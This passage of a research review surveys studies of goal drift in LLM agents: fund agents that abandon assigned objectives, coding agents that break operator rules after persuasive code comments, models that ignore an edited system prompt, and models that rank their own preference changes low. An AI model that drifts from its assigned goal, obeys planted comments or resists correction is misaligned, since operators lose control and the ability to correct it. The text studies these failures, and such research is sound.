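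An agent that keeps putting off the second stage may just be repeating what it has done so far, although it looks like Pitis's procrastinator, which plans to work tomorrow and then plays again. Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the first stage with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores fell substantially, so distance from the prompt explains little of the drift.

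In the other, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random characters. Drift scores rose with the amount of nonsense in the record. However, an agent that copies nonsense places no valid orders, and the scoring counts this as complete drift. The result shows how strongly a model can imitate its record, but not whether it ranks profit above emissions. Arike and colleagues consider the result only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant.

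They also had models continue each other's records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted in its purchases for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues based their main experiment on this idea. They took one 30-quarter record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had newer models continue it for ten more quarters, still under pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued the drift and generally increased it. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which write out their reasoning before acting, usually recognised the right objective but often failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully.

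A model that takes over a record hasn't abandoned a plan, because it never made one, but this is still a practical problem wherever one agent continues another's work. The result may not generalize, since all the models continued the same record.

Menon and colleagues then reversed the two-stage plan, so that the agent first reduced emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then sought profit. In the longer plan, most of the newer models drifted little after the switch, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more. When the models instead continued from a GPT-4o mini record of the longer plan, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. In the shorter plan, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so too.

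The models that failed usually understood that the objective was now profit. They put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they already owned. Their instructions were to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, and the same models had recovered fully in other settings, so neither ambiguity nor lack of skill is an obvious explanation. But an agent that buys for one objective and holds shares for another follows neither, and the experiment doesn't show whether its preference ranking has changed.

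In a further test, each model sought profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. The record did not mention the change, so the agent saw an instruction to reduce emissions followed by 15 quarters in which it had apparently ignored that instruction. The models that kept seeking profit may have been imitating their earlier behavior, or they may have inferred that the operator was satisfied with it.

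Menon and colleagues tested whether the models that best obey the system prompt also drift least. They gave each model conflicting goals, with profit in the system prompt and low emissions in the user message. Comparing the results for four of the models with two of the earlier tests shows only a weak link between obedience and low drift.

| Model (all from 2025) | Followed the system prompt over the user | Continued GPT-4o mini's record under pressure | Adopted the edited objective |
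|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In every run | Returned to the objective | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | In every run | Returned to the objective | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Next most often | Drifted | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rarely | Drifted | Yes |

Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but of the two, only Qwen ignored the edited objective. Obedience to the system prompt may help explain why the two GPT models are steady, but it doesn't predict how the others behave.

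### Assigned and learned objectives

An agent may have objectives from its training as well as from its prompt, and the weight it gives to those from training may depend on what it has just read. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train for.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested for goal drift in agents that write software. They set utility against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. The instructions required the agent to favour one value in each pair, for example by always removing personal details from exported records, or by never doing so. They tested both directions, with and without code comments that argued for the opposing value. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly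 suggestion to a warning about legal compliance. Three models from 2025 (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) each did ten runs of 12 tasks, in random order, under every condition.

GPT-5 mini drifted most. When its instructions favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, it broke the rule in none of its runs at the start and in all of them by the ninth task. Openly planned violations, identified by using a second model to check the agent's messages for signs of intent, showed the same rise. Ten runs leave some uncertainty, since an agent with a 75 per cent chance of breaking the rule in each run would break it in all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The agents hardly drifted when their instructions favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency.

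The other results were less uniform.

- Comments in favour of privacy led GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 to violate instructions that favoured utility. For GPT-5 mini the rate went from no violations without the comments to nearly complete violation with them.
- Comments in favour of security led the same two models to break the convenience rule more and more often.
- Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 barely drifted when efficiency conflicted with security, although Grok broke the rule on every task in one of its ten runs.
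- Grok drifted away from privacy when the comments argued for utility, the reverse of the other two models.

GPT-5 mini and Grok also broke the convenience rule increasingly often without any pressure, but the second model detected no sign that they had planned to. Saebo and colleagues think these may be failures of skill. Lack of skill can't explain the planned violations, and forgetting can't explain why the agents' behaviour depends on which value the rule favours. That asymmetry is therefore the best evidence in these studies that competing objectives influence what an agent does.

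This behavior is still not evidence of a reversed ranking, because an agent with a fixed policy could behave the same way. Suppose an agent gives following its instructions a weight of 5 and adds 1 to the weight of security for every comment that warns of a risk. It follows the instructions until the sixth warning and breaks them from then on. The policy never changes, and the agent could have described it before the first task. Asking GPT-5 mini at the outset what it would do after eight warnings would distinguish this case from a reversal. Showing it the most serious warning on the first task would separate the effect of one strong argument from the effect of many.

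GPT-5 mini was among the steadiest models in the simulated fund, so a model's steadiness in one setting is a poor guide to its steadiness in another. Models also don't always abandon an assigned goal that conflicts with a learned value. Menon and colleagues had agents order emergency room patients by insurance, while the pressure favoured ordering them by medical need. Most of the 2025 models kept ordering by insurance, except the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When models continued a GPT-4o mini record under pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept drifting notably.

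Saebo and colleagues note that they tested only safety-related values, in small codebases and with somewhat contrived rules that forced a choice between two options. They also did little to isolate causes. Menon and colleagues similarly say that real tasks involve more uncertainty and more careful trade-offs than a choice between two goals.

### Whether a model has one ranking

A model can reverse its ranking of outcomes only if it has one, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 23 models did. The models repeatedly chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like Jay's. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. A single utility function with some random noise also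 predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

The method hides some instability because it presents each pair in both orders and combines the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied investments and found that models were coherent about risk and return, but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed.

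Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test than looking for cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, a single ranking with ordinary noise implies that it chooses A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Choosing A over C only 55 per cent of the time breaks this rule without creating a cycle. Seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, both released in 2026, compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. All seven broke the rule more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

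Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several internally consistent rankings and picks one at random for each comparison. In most cases, this account predicted new answers at least as well as a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had nearly four rankings of equal weight, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had about three.

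A model with several rankings resembles an agent whose control passes between components, but several rankings can't explain every violation. Gemma 4 31B broke the stricter rule on all four tasks, even though the method found only one ranking for three of them. Several models also had multiple rankings of cities by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third in some rankings and forty-first in another, which is confusion about a fact rather than a conflict of values. Chawla and colleagues add that correlated errors could look like multiple rankings, and that nobody has independently checked whether the inferred rankings exist inside the models.

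Even if they do exist, it matters when the model switches rankings. If it picks one of two rankings at random for each answer, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, two answers will come from different rankings 42 per cent of the time. That holds whether the answers are a minute or a week apart, so the disagreement is noise, like that of the diner who hardly cares whether they get soup or salad. An agent that keeps one ranking while planning and another while acting would fit the theory better. To detect this, researchers would have to compare answers within and between stages of a single task.

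Models can also give inconsistent estimates of a person's preferences when asked about them in different ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and the listed prices are $200 and $250. The second flight is the better deal by $30, so the model should answer that the second flight's price would have to rise by $30. The models' answers to the two types of question disagreed substantially, and averaging over repeated answers did not remove the difference.

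An agent that traded on such answers might be open to a money pump. Suppose it would pay $20 to exchange A for B and $20 more to exchange B for C, but values C only $25 above A when it compares them directly. A dealer could collect $40 for the two exchanges, pay $25 to swap C back for A, and keep $15. Ford and colleagues compared stated prices for direct exchanges and for chains of this kind, but did not have a dealer trade with the models. Lucassen and colleagues did not do so either in their study of preference cycles. We therefore do not know how much a dealer could extract from a current model, or whether the model would pay for a commitment to stop him.

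A model's apparent preferences can also change with the length of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values implied by short decisions on everyday dilemmas with the order of arguments in longer answers. They tested open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two measures were only weakly correlated, and training the models to follow human preferences improved consistency modestly. Part of the gap may come from the difference between the measures, since a writer can put the most familiar argument first without considering it the most important. But answers with five arguments also matched those with ten or twenty rather poorly, even though both were measured the same way.

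### Choices between sooner and later

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after 1 to 60 months. The value that GPT-4o, from 2024, placed on a delayed payment closely followed a hyperbolic curve, while a constant discount factor fitted poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better. The main analysis excluded models whose answers were too erratic to produce a consistent curve.

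If GPT-4o applied the same curve at every date, it would be present-biased and would abandon some of its plans to wait. But all the questions concerned a single decision date, which is the flaw that Millner and Heal found in Jackson and Yariv's experiment. Each question also included an immediate payment, so the model never compared two delayed payments, and even the violation of stationarity is inferred from the shape of the curve.

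*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats stability across contexts as something to measure alongside the discount function. A test like Halevy's could measure stability across dates, but instead of waiting four weeks, the experimenter could tell the model that they had passed and repeat the question. If the first answer stayed in the record, the model could copy it and look consistent. Removing that answer would leave the model with no plan to keep, but would show whether its ranking depends on the date.

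### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

Even a clear reversal in a model's answers would matter little if those answers had no effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences affect behaviour in seven models, including the 2026 models GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between outcomes, such as different policies or saving lives in different countries. A single ranking predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the model to write an essay, a grant summary, an incident report or a translation, and promised that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if its work was the best.

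Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8 per cent, which shows that the judges could recognise better work. Outcomes that most models have probably learned to avoid, such as harmful causes, did reduce quality, so the models were not ignoring the promised outcome altogether.

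Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions. The two results are compatible, because naming a favourite only requires choosing between outcomes, while writing a good essay requires effort towards one. An agent whose survey answers are coherent or cyclic therefore won't necessarily behave that way on a long task.

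### Remedies

Clearer instructions are the simplest remedy, and they work best when drift comes from ambiguity. In the simulated fund, the stronger prompt significantly reduced drift for all four 2024 models and both objectives, from scores as high as 0.93 to nearly zero. Menon and colleagues compared two explicit prompts, one of which also stated that the budget included shares the fund already owned. With that addition, GPT-5 mini returned fully to its objective after taking over GPT-4o mini's record. Most other models improved little or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse.

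The strong prompt resembles a strict priority order, except that it instructed the agent to ignore emissions. An agent with a strict priority order would still use emissions to choose between two equally profitable shares. The prompt also didn't settle every conflict. Arike and colleagues used it in all of their two-stage experiments, and most of the models still drifted. Another kind of priority order ranks instructions by their source, so that the system prompt always overrides the user. Qwen3-235B followed this order fairly often and still drifted.

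Reasoning before acting had mixed effects. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the edited objective that the standard version ignored. It also did better in the two-stage plan when the first stage lasted 16 quarters, but both versions drifted when that stage lasted 32. In the emergency room, the thinking version drifted under pressure, but the standard version did not. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning helped in both the fund and the emergency room.

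Another approach is to have a separate program watch the agent, much as Odysseus's crew enforced his plan. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a supervisor that reads the agent's record and intervenes when the agent seems to be going wrong. On seven sets of questions that required searching for information, an untrained supervisor raised scores by 1.84 points, and a trained one raised them by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain to 17.11 points. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse, while the trained one added 5.34 points.

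These gains are in task performance, and "goal drift" means something different here. In one example, an agent keeps searching for the same film after it has found the actress it needed, which looks more like poor search than a change of preference. Another example is closer to a conflict between components. An agent that checks its team's answers repeatedly rejects correct ones because it gives too much weight to avoiding errors. A supervisor that judges the team by its overall result can override these rejections. Training the supervisor to protect an operator's objective would be harder on tasks that, unlike search questions, have no correct answer to reward.

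### When an agent should change course

Menon and colleagues warn that agents can currently do less harm by deception or manipulation because they cannot pursue goals steadily over long tasks. An agent that never drifts could pursue a harmful objective for longer, and might also resist correction.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of such resistance in models' stated preferences. They asked models to rank possible futures, including some in which the model had come to prefer an outcome it now ranks lower. The larger the model, the lower it ranked futures in which its strongest preferences had changed. This fits Omohundro's prediction that agents will protect their utility functions, but Mazeika and colleagues stress that it doesn't show models actively resisting change. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason for caution, since a model's survey rankings may not influence what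 it does.

The test with the edited prompt comes closer to measuring behaviour. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profit after the operator had replaced that objective. If an intruder had given the new instruction, the same persistence would have protected the operator. The drift score would be the same in both cases, because it measures only how closely the agent follows one objective. A better test would vary who asks for the change and whether that person has the authority to make it.

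When GPT-5 mini, working as a coding agent, breaks an efficiency rule because of a security warning in a code comment, it may be preventing a real breach that the operator overlooked. But anyone who can add comments to the code could invent such a warning. An agent that could stop and ask its operator would not have to decide on its own whether the warning is real.
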